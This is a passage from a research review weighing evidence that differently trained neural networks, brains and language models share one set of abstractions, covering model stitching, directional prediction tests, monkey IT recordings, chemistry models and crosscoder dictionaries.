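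These results are compatible with the idea that stitching tests for information about the label, because the colours and clusters did determine the labels. But they undermine the inference that A and B make the same distinctions. If every 7 in a data set is green and nothing else is, sorting by colour and sorting by shape divide those images in the same way. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher needs images in which colour and shape vary independently.

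Smith and colleagues also argue that a stitched network can be more accurate than B without A's representation being better. They stitched a network that relied on colour into one that relied on shape, then did the reverse, and accuracy improved in both directions at some layers. One network also improved when stitched to itself. The map itself can evidently add accuracy, so the improvements that Bansal and colleagues found are not clear evidence that the weaker networks' concepts were contained in the stronger ones'.

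### Late layers into early ones

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small image classifiers and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of layers in one network to every block in the other. A layer stitched well into every layer that came proportionally earlier in the receiving network, although they had expected it to match only one or two. Stitching early layers into late ones worked much less well.

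The layers' information about the image is nested the other way. Each layer in a network is computed from the one before, so the early layers contain all the information in the late ones, plus details that the late ones have lost. But the stitching task requires only the image's class, which both layers contain and which the late layer holds in a form that a simple map can use. So even a large asymmetry in stitching doesn't show which representation contains the other.

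Hernandez and colleagues considered both this explanation and the possibility that the map "hacks" the receiving network by giving it unnatural activity that happens to produce the right answers. Their own checks were inconclusive. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) argues for the second explanation and attributes the problem to the training method. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) had distinguished two ways to fit the map. Task loss matching adjusts it until the stitched network performs the task well. Direct matching adjusts it to reproduce B's normal activity as closely as possible, without using the labels.

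Balogh and Jelasity applied a basic check, that each layer of a network should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. They trained ten ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, and ten vision transformers. Task loss matching passed the check for only 64% of layers in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers, while direct matching passed it for every layer. When they scored direct matching by how closely it reproduced the target activity, it also found the corresponding layer in separately trained ResNets 92.5% of the time. For transformers the figure was only 25%, and the best measure, CKA, reached only 35%. We should therefore be cautious about claims that a particular layer of one transformer matches a particular layer of another.

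### Information that is present but unused

A regression may succeed because A carries information that A never uses. For example, if a network passes its whole input along, its layers contain everything that any other network could compute from the same input, but so do the raw pixels. Decoding information from a pattern of brain activity doesn't by itself establish that the pattern represents it, because, according to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, the pattern must also serve to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

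Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that what a representation contains can differ greatly from what the network uses. They derived all the optimal solutions for two-layer linear networks and found that almost any pattern of hidden-layer activity is compatible with the same outputs. In one solution, the hidden activity for a set of items formed the outline of an elephant. They also trained a non-linear network to classify handwritten digits, then rearranged its activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

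They then ran linear regressions between simulated networks, some of which computed the same function. R² was slightly higher on average when the functions matched, but it depended mostly on whether the hidden layers carried input that was irrelevant to the task. A layer that carried both relevant and irrelevant input could predict a layer that kept only the relevant part, but the reverse prediction was poor. One would expect this pattern from nested representations, and the information in these layers is nested, but it doesn't follow that the network with more information has the other's concepts.

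Braun and colleagues found that most of this freedom disappears if a linear network must minimize the damage from small random errors in its weights. The training data then determine how similar the network's hidden activity is for every pair of inputs. Their digit network's representation also reflected its task before they rearranged it. The elephants therefore show that such representations are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them, so researchers have to check how much unused information a particular network carries.

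### Inputs that one network cannot tell apart

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) test for a coarsening more directly, by checking whether inputs that produce similar activity in A also do so in B. For each training image, they adjust random noise until A's activity is almost the same as for the original image. They then fit the stitching map on these artificial images, using B's responses to them as the targets. The map will work on ordinary images if B responds to each artificial image as it does to the original. Otherwise, the map is fitted to the wrong targets and the stitched network fails.

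In one experiment, network A learned to classify photographs using coloured pixels that the researchers had added to indicate the class, while network B learned from the unaltered photographs. Their deeper layers appeared highly similar under ordinary stitching, whichever way the researchers fitted the map. In the new test, their similarity quickly fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting point scored higher, and networks trained with different objectives scored in between. Earlier stitching experiments had also found ordinary networks to be similar to networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen alterations to images, but the new test showed differences between them.

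However, the artificial images need not resemble anything in the environment. Two networks could sort every real photograph in the same way and still respond differently to patterns generated from noise. The shared-set claim concerns the situations that learners meet, so failing this test doesn't refute it. Passing the test is still much stronger evidence of containment than a successful ordinary stitch. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard of similarity exists for judging any of these methods.

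### A defensible protocol

A researcher who wants to claim that A's representation contains B's could combine these methods as follows.

1. Choose inputs in which the clues that A and B might rely on vary independently. Decide on the layers, the families of maps and the acceptable error in advance.
2. Fit maps in both directions by direct matching. Measure R² on new inputs, some of them from classes that played no part in the fitting, and report both values.
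3. Feed the mapped activity into the receiving network's later layers and compare the answers with that network's own, one input at a time. Use the finest task available.
4. Fit the same maps to raw inputs, an untrained network and clustered noise, to find out how much the maps achieve by themselves. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure unwanted learning. For a realistic upper limit, retrain each network from a new random start and map between the two copies.
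5. Repeat the comparison with increasingly powerful maps, from rotations to small non-linear networks, and publish the whole series.
6. Look for inputs that A barely distinguishes, including natural ones, and check whether B distinguishes them.
7. Remove from A's activity the directions that the map relies on. If A's own answers don't change, A wasn't using that information.

There is good evidence that A's representation contains B's if A predicts B about as well as a retrained copy of B does, B predicts A much less well than a retrained copy of A does, and the controls fail. If neither network predicts the other well, they might have different parts of one list of concepts, like the pair in the table that shares only velocity, or they might have rival concepts. To tell which, the researcher needs a list of candidate concepts written down beforehand, because comparing the two networks is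 not enough.

An unrestricted affine map can undo blends, so detecting them requires a separate test. Bansal and colleagues note that one can choose the family of maps to suit the question, for example by allowing only reorderings of units. A map that can only reorder and rescale units tests for what Yamins and Nayebi call strong alignment. If this map fails but an unrestricted affine map succeeds in both directions, the two networks have the same information but divide it differently among their units.

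## What do such tests find when training data or senses differ?

### Text without senses

If differently trained systems learn parts of one shared set of abstractions, a learner that lacks a sense should have only some of the abstractions that other learners have. Language models are a good test of this because they have read about flowers but never smelled one. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and one with 3,500, and the models received the same instructions as the raters. Seven questions, such as how arousing a word is or how easy it is to imagine, did not mention a particular sense. Six asked how strongly people experience what the word refers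 to through a given sense, and five asked how much they act on it with a given part of the body.

For each question, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings were less similar to one person's ratings than another person's were. The table counts the questions on which they did not find the model's ratings to be less similar.

| Model | Trained on images | No particular sense (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
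|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models matched people in 6 of 14 comparisons that involved no particular sense and in none of the 22 that involved senses or movement. The test is also fairly lenient, because a model trained on text by millions of people tends towards the average opinion, which is usually closer to any one person's ratings than another person's ratings are.

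This looks like a missing subset, and Xu and colleagues found that the models with visual training were closer to people on vision questions. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, matched people on none of the sensory questions. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. When Xu and colleagues compared how whole sets of words were arranged relative to each other, the two OpenAI models' correlations with people were only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the general questions, but about 0.21 lower on movement. For the two Google models, both gaps were more than 0.2. All four models date from 2022 and 2023, so current models may do better.

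A model might also have the information but fail to use it when asked for a number. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested this by training GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and comparing it with people on a separate set of 1,572. The correlation between the model's arrangement of these 1,572 words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the model's match with people on movement, from 0.105 to 0.345.

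Ratings of 2,358 words cannot teach a model what a different set of things smells like, so most of that information must already have been in the model, and the extra training taught it to express it. Before that training, the model's ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. A lack of visual data is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-4o-mini can process images. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, which Wu and colleagues attribute to raters having given nearly every word a low score for taste. They also trained a version on questions and answers about the senses, and it improved very little at giving ratings, so the format of the test matters a great deal.

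The models' concepts are therefore still best described as a subset of people's, but the missing part is smaller than the first study suggests. Ratings may also be unable to measure most of it, because a model can learn from text that people smell roses strongly without having anything like the smell. Xu and colleagues cite similar findings about people born with limited vision, who can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. Both studies also used symmetric comparisons, so they can't show whether people's concepts include all of the models' concepts.

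### Images, shapes and text

Zhang and colleagues applied the directional test based on cycles of nearest neighbours to 22 models of images, 29 of language and 7 of 3D shapes. Apart from a few controls, each model had been trained on only one kind of data. To compare images with language, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the accompanying text. With ten neighbours at each step, the average score was 0.577 from images to language and 0.566 from language to images. This gap of about 0.01 is small, but it had the same sign in 530 of the 638 pairs of models. The gap was 0.030 between shapes and language and 0.046 between shapes and images.

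Zhang and colleagues conclude that other representations converge towards language as an end point, which goes well beyond their data. They compared finished models, so they didn't observe any model moving towards language. The gap also doesn't grow with model size, though one might expect it to change if larger models had converged further. The largest gap was between shapes and images, a comparison that didn't involve language.

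A more modest reading is that language models have more coherent neighbourhoods and so provide a steadier frame of reference, which isn't the same as containment. Tighter clustering alone can produce such a gap, and real language models cluster their points tightly in the layers that align best with vision, so clustering could explain the whole result. A second directional measure, adapted from CKA, gave the same direction for images and language but the opposite direction for shapes and images. However, that measure is sensitive to how many dimensions each model has.

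There is also reason to doubt that either model's representations contain all the information in the other's. A photograph of a bridge shows the colour of the water, which the text may not mention, and the text may give the year the bridge opened, which the photograph doesn't show. Neither input can be worked out from the other, so the same should be true of good representations of them. The two models could still have learned different parts of one set of concepts, but the cycle test can't distinguish that case from one where they learned rival concepts.

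Zhang and colleagues also argue that language is the end point because language models have the most similar representations to one another. Their average CKA was 0.904, compared with 0.857 for image models and 0.440 for shape models. But the 29 language models came from only five families, and language models tend to learn from overlapping web text. The shape models have more varied designs. Shared data and design may therefore account for much of the difference.

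### Networks and monkey brains

An image classifier and a monkey have seen different things, through different sensors and for different purposes, but the network's activity can predict much of the activity in the monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region that primates use to recognise objects. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), Muzellec and Kar also tested how well IT activity predicts the activity of each unit in a network. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the study used 1,320 realistic pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, and 300 drawings, outlines and other variants.

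The networks that best predicted the brain recordings explained about 50% of the variance in them, but many of these networks contained units that the recordings could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, the results were similar in both directions.

If IT held a subset of the network's information, the network would predict IT almost perfectly once noise was removed, and only prediction in the reverse direction would be poor. A forward score of 50% suggests that each side has information the other lacks. Suppose IT represented 24 independent quantities of equal variance, a network represented 100, and they shared 12. The network would explain 50% of IT's variance, and IT would explain 12% of the network's. By the partition test, these representations cross-cut, but both could still be parts of one longer list of quantities.

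The comparison between monkeys makes it unlikely that noisy recordings alone cause the asymmetry, but limited sampling could still contribute. Electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons in IT, so a network unit that the recorded neurons can't predict may still be predictable from the whole region. Comparing two monkeys doesn't test for this, because both sets of recordings are small samples of the same kind.

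The shape of the network's activity is another possible cause of the asymmetry. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an image network without labels and added a penalty that controlled its spectrum, which is how its variance is spread over dimensions. A steeper spectrum concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions. Recordings from 168 sites in macaque IT, covering 3,200 images, explained 12% of the variance in the original network's units and 29% in the networks with the steepest spectra. The penalty therefore removed a large part of the asymmetry without using brain data in training.

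This made forward prediction worse. Kostousov and colleagues call the drop modest, but it seems larger judging by their combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the two directions. That score rose from about 20% to 31%, which implies that forward prediction fell from over 40% to about a third. The reverse scores also kept improving after the spectrum became steeper than the one earlier researchers had measured in visual cortex, so the networks were not simply becoming more like the brain in this respect. A representation with fewer effective dimensions is easier to predict from almost anything. These results come from one type of network, one layer and one set of recordings.

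Both research groups also looked for a part that networks and brains share. Muzellec and Kar divided a network's units into "common" units, which IT activity predicts well, and "unique" units, which it doesn't. Kostousov and colleagues counted the best-predicted 20% as common. For these units, forward and reverse prediction were about equal at intermediate penalty settings. With the steepest spectra, the asymmetry switched direction, with 37% for forward prediction and 45% for reverse.

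Choosing the best-predicted units guarantees a high reverse score, so the near-symmetry is partly a product of the selection. Behaviour is a more independent check. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar found that the best-predicted units were also better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how well people and macaques tell objects apart. This is decent evidence that networks and primates share a core that matters for recognising objects. The unique units could be additional natural abstractions, arbitrary blends or by-products of training, and prediction in either direction cannot distinguish these possibilities.

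Brains and networks may divide up even their common core differently. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* compares brain regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places with network units that are similarly selective. The units don't show the stable response patterns that the brain regions do, but weighted sums of many network features predict how those regions respond. We would expect both results if the networks represented blends of the quantities that the brain represents. However, a region in a brain scan averages over very many neurons, so it may be wrong to compare it with a single unit.

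The results also depend heavily on which maps the researchers allow. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes basing this choice on the maps needed to relate one animal's brain responses to another's. This gives the choice a biological justification, which arbitrary linear maps lack. Networks whose units are laid out across a surface, as neurons are in the cortex, did better in the resulting comparisons.

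### Molecules and materials

In chemistry, models can take very different inputs that describe the same thing. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 59 models the same structures and compared the activity in their last hidden layers. Some of the models represent a molecule as a string of characters, some use the 3D positions of its atoms, some work with proteins, and a few are general language models.

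A string records which atoms are bonded to which. It contains roughly a subset of the information in the 3D structure, because the positions of the atoms determine the bonds, but molecules with the same bonds can bend into many shapes. The models trained on strings still aligned fairly well with the 3D models on a set of small molecules. The scores were lower than those between two 3D models, but higher than the best Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that every molecule in this set is close to its lowest-energy shape, so its bonds determine nearly everything else about it. As with smooth light spectra and colour sensors, a regularity in the environment makes the two inputs almost equivalent.

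For materials like those in the training data, models that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate model. To find out what the less accurate models had learned, Edamadaka and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance, which tests whether the structures closest together in one representation are also close together in another, and vice versa. If this holds only from the first to the second, the first contains the information in the second, and if it holds in neither direction, the two contain unrelated information.

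The weak models mostly showed the last pattern, holding nearly unrelated information even about familiar materials. Poor training explains this better than cross-cutting concepts do, because the differences shrink as the models become more accurate. To be evidence of cross-cutting concepts, the differences would have to persist among models that predict well.

MACE-OFF, a model trained on small organic molecules, is a possible exception. It predicts the energies of small molecules accurately but is not very similar to the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it is stuck in a local optimum, meaning a solution that small changes can't improve although a better one exists. They point out that one of the other models does much better on a more varied test. Their argument is reasonable because it rests on accuracy and not just on MACE-OFF being in the minority. Still,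 there were only a few accurate models, so one exception leaves some possibility that a different set of abstractions could work as well.

The results were very different when the researchers tested models trained on materials with large molecules unlike any in their training data. Nearly all the models predicted badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information as one another. The models all seem to have fallen back on similar coarse abstractions, which left out most of the details that distinguish one molecule from another.

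This agreement probably reflects little about molecules, because the models now grouped by architecture, whereas on familiar materials they had grouped by training data. The similarity comes from how the models are built, which is close to what Kulveit warned about. A high similarity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the models are also accurate on the same inputs.

### One design, different data

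Two of these models share a design, called eSEN, but were trained on different collections of materials. One of them was more similar to a model of a different design trained on the same collection than to the other eSEN model, so training data had more influence than architecture. However, the energies in the two collections were calculated with different settings, so the two eSEN models were also learning slightly different targets.

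MACE-MP has a very similar design to MACE-OFF but was trained on materials instead of small molecules. This pair comes nearest to a test with separate data, and the two models' representations were far apart. More generally, Edamadaka and colleagues report that models trained on the same data nearly always had identical information about small molecules, while models trained on different data often had unrelated information. This is in tension with their headline finding that models trained on different datasets represent small molecules very similarly. That finding relies mainly on symmetric scores, while the less favourable result comes from the directional score.

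Results from image models are more encouraging. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they measured how similar its activity was for every pair of photographs and broke this pattern down into 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for animals, for example, and another for food. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on a single model gave a median of 0.84. Most models had both widely shared and nearly unique dimensions.

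Seven of the models had the same architecture and objective, matching images with captions, but each learned from a different web collection. Their average scores varied less than those of seven models picked at random. A comparison of six models trained on the standard ImageNet collection with six trained on a much larger version also found no difference.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. A model's average score shows how typical its dimensions are, so two models could score equally without sharing dimensions. Large web collections also contain many of the same kinds of picture, and the smaller version of ImageNet has much of the same content as the larger one. The contrast with MACE may simply reflect how much the datasets overlap.

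The task seemed to matter more than the data. Mahner and colleagues examined 25 networks that had the same architecture and were trained on the same images, but each for a different task, such as recognising objects, judging depth or removing noise. Average scores for the groups of tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 models. The dimensions of networks that recognised objects or scenes were the most widely shared, and those of the network that removed noise were the least widely shared.

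The most widely shared dimensions mainly separated one kind of object from another, while the least shared mainly varied within a kind. This fits the idea that models share broad categories and each refines them in its own way. Shared human labels could produce the same pattern, since many of the models had learned from people's categories or captions. Mahner and colleagues found some evidence that labels aren't the whole explanation. When they split each model's dimensions in half by how widely they were shared, the more shared half better predicted activity in macaque IT, and macaques don't learn human labels. That half also correctly predicted people's choice of the odd one out among three objects 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the less shared half and 33% for guessing.

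The less shared dimensions contributed about as much to each model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones did. Human raters found no visual or conceptual theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions. These might be noise, blends, or useful distinctions that people have no concept for. The method would also miss some shared structure, because it can only describe a model as a sum of non-negative parts.

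A cleaner experiment would train one architecture twice, on classes with no overlap, such as animals and tools, and then compare the two networks in both directions on pictures from both sets. Lenc and Vedaldi found a match between the early layers of networks trained on places and on objects, but those layers respond mostly to edges and colours, which both kinds of photograph contain. Their result doesn't show whether the later layers, where networks separate categories, would also match.

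## Can several models be described with one dictionary of features?

A test for rival concepts needs a list of candidate concepts. One way to get this list is to fit a single dictionary of features to several models at once and record which models use each entry. If every model used a selection of entries from one limited dictionary, the models would have learned parts of one shared set of abstractions in the most literal sense.

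### How sparse autoencoders and crosscoders work

For every token it reads (a word or a piece of one), a language model's layer produces a list of numbers, perhaps 2,048 of them. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network packs more features into the layer than it has units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. Its encoder turns the layer's activity x into a much longer list of strengths, one for each entry in the dictionary:

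f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the few entries that remain:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry has its own direction in the layer's activity, given by a column of W_dec. Apart from a constant, x̂ is the sum of the active entries' directions, each multiplied by the entry's strength. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few entries active. Some designs keep the number of active entries low with an L1 penalty, which grows with their total strength. TopK designs keep only the k strongest entries.

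Sparsity is the reason to hope that a dictionary's entries will match natural features rather than blends of them. Suppose a layer has one feature for French text and one for computer code, which rarely occur together. A dictionary with an entry for each needs only one active entry to represent either feature, while a dictionary of two blends needs both. But this works only for features that are usually absent. A gear always has a velocity and a temperature, so sparsity gives little reason to prefer separate entries for them.

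A crosscoder extends the method to two or more models run on the same text. Its encoder combines the models' activity into one strength for each dictionary entry. Each model has its own decoder, so every entry has a direction d_A in model A and a direction d_B in model B. The usual test of which models use an entry is the relative length |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|). A value near 0.5 means that both models use the entry, and a value near 1 means that only A does. Because the models share these strengths, an ordinary crosscoder can't show that an entry is active in one model and inactive in the other.

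### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) avoids this limitation by giving each model its own encoder as well as its own decoder. The paper fits one dictionary of 32,768 entries to four small language models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models divide text into tokens differently (one may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9"), so the paper compares activity only at points where all four have processed the same text.

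Half of the time, training added up the strengths from the four encoders, scaled so that no model dominated, and kept the same 128 entries for every model. The rest of the time, a single model's encoder picked the 128 entries. Training also rewarded the dictionary for rebuilding each model's activity from the other models' strengths.

When each model picked its own entries, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activity. Four separate autoencoders explained 83.1%, so the shared one retained 96.6% of their performance. This is limited evidence of shared features, because the shared dictionary has about 478 million adjustable numbers, as many as four separate dictionaries of the same width, and the models mainly share the numbering of the entries. A model can score well on its own activity even if entry 500 means different things in Qwen and Gemma.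 In an earlier, smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the reward for rebuilding one model's activity from the strengths of another model's entries. Each model's reconstruction of its own activity hardly changed, but the variance explained across models fell from 60% to 4%.

The correlations are better evidence. For each entry in the shared dictionary, the researchers measured how closely its strength in one model followed its strength in another on new text, with entries selected separately for each model. The median correlation was 0.785. When they instead matched each entry in a separately trained dictionary with the best-correlated entry in another model's dictionary, the median was only 0.428.

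They also counted the models that picked each entry on at least 0.1% of tokens.

| Models that use the entry | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 |
| Two or three | 1,650 |
| One | 1,144 |
| None | 19,190 |

All four models use 79% of the 13,570 entries that pass this threshold, and 8% belong to a single model. The 8% is probably an overestimate. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 entries seemed to belong to one model, but only 305 of them still did in a sample of 100,000. Another 497 were shared, and nearly all the rest fell below the threshold. Ognev and colleagues also examined the 66 single-model entries with the least evidence of correlation across models, using the strengths before any selection. Other models clearly responded to 41 of these, and only 24 entries, or 0.07% of the dictionary, were active in just one model. Of those 24, 21 belonged to Gemma, whose activity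 is on a very different scale from the others'.

An entry can respond to the same text in two models but serve a different function in each. The researchers scored each labelled entry on how strongly it reflected a model's input and how strongly it affected the output. Across pairs of models, these scores correlated at only about 0.5, which the researchers describe as partial functional agreement.

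In their most useful experiment for the shared-set claim, they froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only an encoder and a decoder for each. When they held out each of the four models in turn, the attached model reached about 98% of the explained variance of its own separate autoencoder. The figure was 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a substantially different design, and 101% for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another developer. The attached models' feature strengths also matched those of the original models about as well as the originals matched one another.

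This experiment comes closer than the others to specifying the shared set before examining a new model, which a test of discreteness requires. But the new encoders learned partly by imitating the original models' choice of entries. The experiment shows that a new model's activity contains the information needed to use the old dictionary, but not that the new model would have divided that information in the same way.

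### Entries that belong to one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked specifically for differences between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using a dictionary of 131,072 entries. They reserved 6,554 entries for each model in advance and left the other 117,964 for both. The 5% reserved for each model is therefore a design choice and doesn't measure how much the models differ.

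Strengthening one of the entries reserved for Qwen made the model write Chinese Communist Party propaganda, and weakening it led to franker answers about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening one of Llama's reserved entries made it assert American superiority. In a second comparison, an entry reserved for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. A linear map trained to translate activity from one model to the other failed to reproduce these effects.

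However, most of the exclusive entries did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept. Llama may encode what the Party's positions are without having a single direction for agreeing with them. An exclusive entry is therefore weak evidence that the other model lacks the concept, and even weaker evidence that the two models have rival concepts.

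Training two models on the same text can isolate the effect of differences in their design. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was an ordinary dense model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Using a crosscoder, they found 18,940 entries shared by both models, 3,226 for the dense model alone and 910 for the mixture of experts alone.

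At face value, the mixture of experts' entries are nearly nested within the dense model's. The dense model lacks about 5% of the mixture of experts' entries, while the mixture of experts lacks about 15% of the dense model's. But the entries didn't fall into three distinct groups, so these counts depend on the chosen cutoffs (relative lengths of 0.3 and 0.7). Many of the entries classed as shared in a standard crosscoder also had nearly unrelated directions in the two models, which Chaudhari and colleagues took as a sign that the method overestimates sharing. That inference seems doubtful, because separately trained networks can use different directions for the same feature. Their remedy, which forced some entries to have the same direction in both models, may suit two versions of one model better than two models trained from scratch.

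A larger model might have entries that a smaller one lacks. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fitted each crosscoder to a teacher model and to a 1.5-billion-parameter student before and after training with the teacher's feedback. For two 7-billion-parameter teachers, there were 42 and 30 entries in which the teacher accounted for more than half of the total length across the three models. The student acquired none of these entries and mostly changed how often it used ones it already shared with the teacher. This is consistent with the smaller model having a subset of the larger one's features, but the test couldn't have detected entries that only the student had. Such an entry would be split about equally between the student's two versions, so neither would account for more than half of its length.

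### How entries change during training

A crosscoder can also compare one model at different stages of training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. In one of these models, Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. They fitted a dictionary of 16,384 entries to several stages at once and estimated how much removing each entry would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb at each stage.

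Entries that mattered after 1 billion tokens included detectors for word endings such as "-ans" and "-ists". An entry for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", hardly mattered then but was important at 4 billion. At 286 billion, the important entries included detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. Bayazit and colleagues describe a gradual merging in which detectors for particular tokens or languages give way to detectors for more general concepts.

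Some later concepts are coarser versions of earlier ones, so a model doesn't develop only by dividing its first concepts more finely. However, the measure covers only one task, and an entry that stops mattering for verbs may still be present in the network. Development also wasn't always smooth. An entry for "man" had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. That could be a real change in what the model relied on or an artifact of how the crosscoder divided up the model's activity.

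### Sharing that the method creates

The training objective affects how many entries look shared. If a crosscoder can activate only 200 entries at a time, an entry that describes both models uses one of those places where two exclusive entries would use two. Training therefore favors combining features wherever possible, even different features that happen to occur together. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial models with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving entries for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false ones.

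Choosing entries jointly also inflates agreement. Ognev and colleagues tested an earlier method called SPARC and found that the median correlation between models was 0.94 when entries were chosen jointly, but zero when they were chosen separately for each model. Rarely used entries caused most of the drop, and a core of about 7,600 still agreed well. Their own dictionary fell only from 0.90 to 0.785 on the same test, which is a good reason to take its result more seriously.

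A crosscoder can also make a shared feature look exclusive. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, notes that an L1 penalty can cause this by shrinking an entry's direction more in one condition than in another. A crosscoder can also split one shared feature among several entries that each look exclusive. As a safeguard, the study fits a second crosscoder to data with no systematic difference and requires at least twice as many exclusive entries in the real comparison. The equivalent control for the dense model and the mixture of experts would be to compare two dense models trained from different random starts. Without that control, it is unclear how many of the 3,226 and 910 exclusive entries are related to design.

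### One model, many dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders trained on the same network often learn different dictionaries. The dictionaries should be the same if the network has one discrete set of features and autoencoders reliably find it. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activity and changed only the random starting point. They then paired up entries from the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the two entries had very similar encoder directions and very similar decoder directions. The dictionaries shared 42% of their entries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 entries.

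Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight, and some of these had clear interpretations. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, likewise reports that often fewer than half of the features recur, although frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable.

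These disagreements come from the tool, since there is only one learner. In SharedSAE's comparison, matching two separate dictionaries for the same Qwen model gave a median correlation of 0.77, while matching dictionaries for different models by the same procedure gave 0.45. So the models differ by more than random starts explain, but comparing separate dictionaries also makes them look more different than they are.

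In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which entries recur. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average reappearance rate was about 75%. The unstable entries were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable entries did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

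This supports discreteness fairly well, because the part of the dictionary that contributes most to the reconstruction recurs across runs. The unstable part looks more like the blends that sub-claim 1b says should be rare. Its individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same space, so each autoencoder seems to have divided one region of activity in its own way. The evidence for a common region is only moderate, because the region takes up roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap between runs was inevitable.

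Training one dictionary for all the models means making the arbitrary choices only once, which avoids the mismatch between separate runs. A shared dictionary can therefore show that a common description exists, but not that it is the only one. Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary from three random starts, and the explained variance agreed to within 0.003. Similar scores can't establish that the three dictionaries have the same entries, which is what matters for discreteness.

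### Is there a right size for a dictionary?

The size of a dictionary also affects which concepts appear in it. In one well-known case, a small autoencoder had a single entry for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger one had separate entries for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues against some researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features, or canonical units, which would have to be unique, complete and impossible to divide further.

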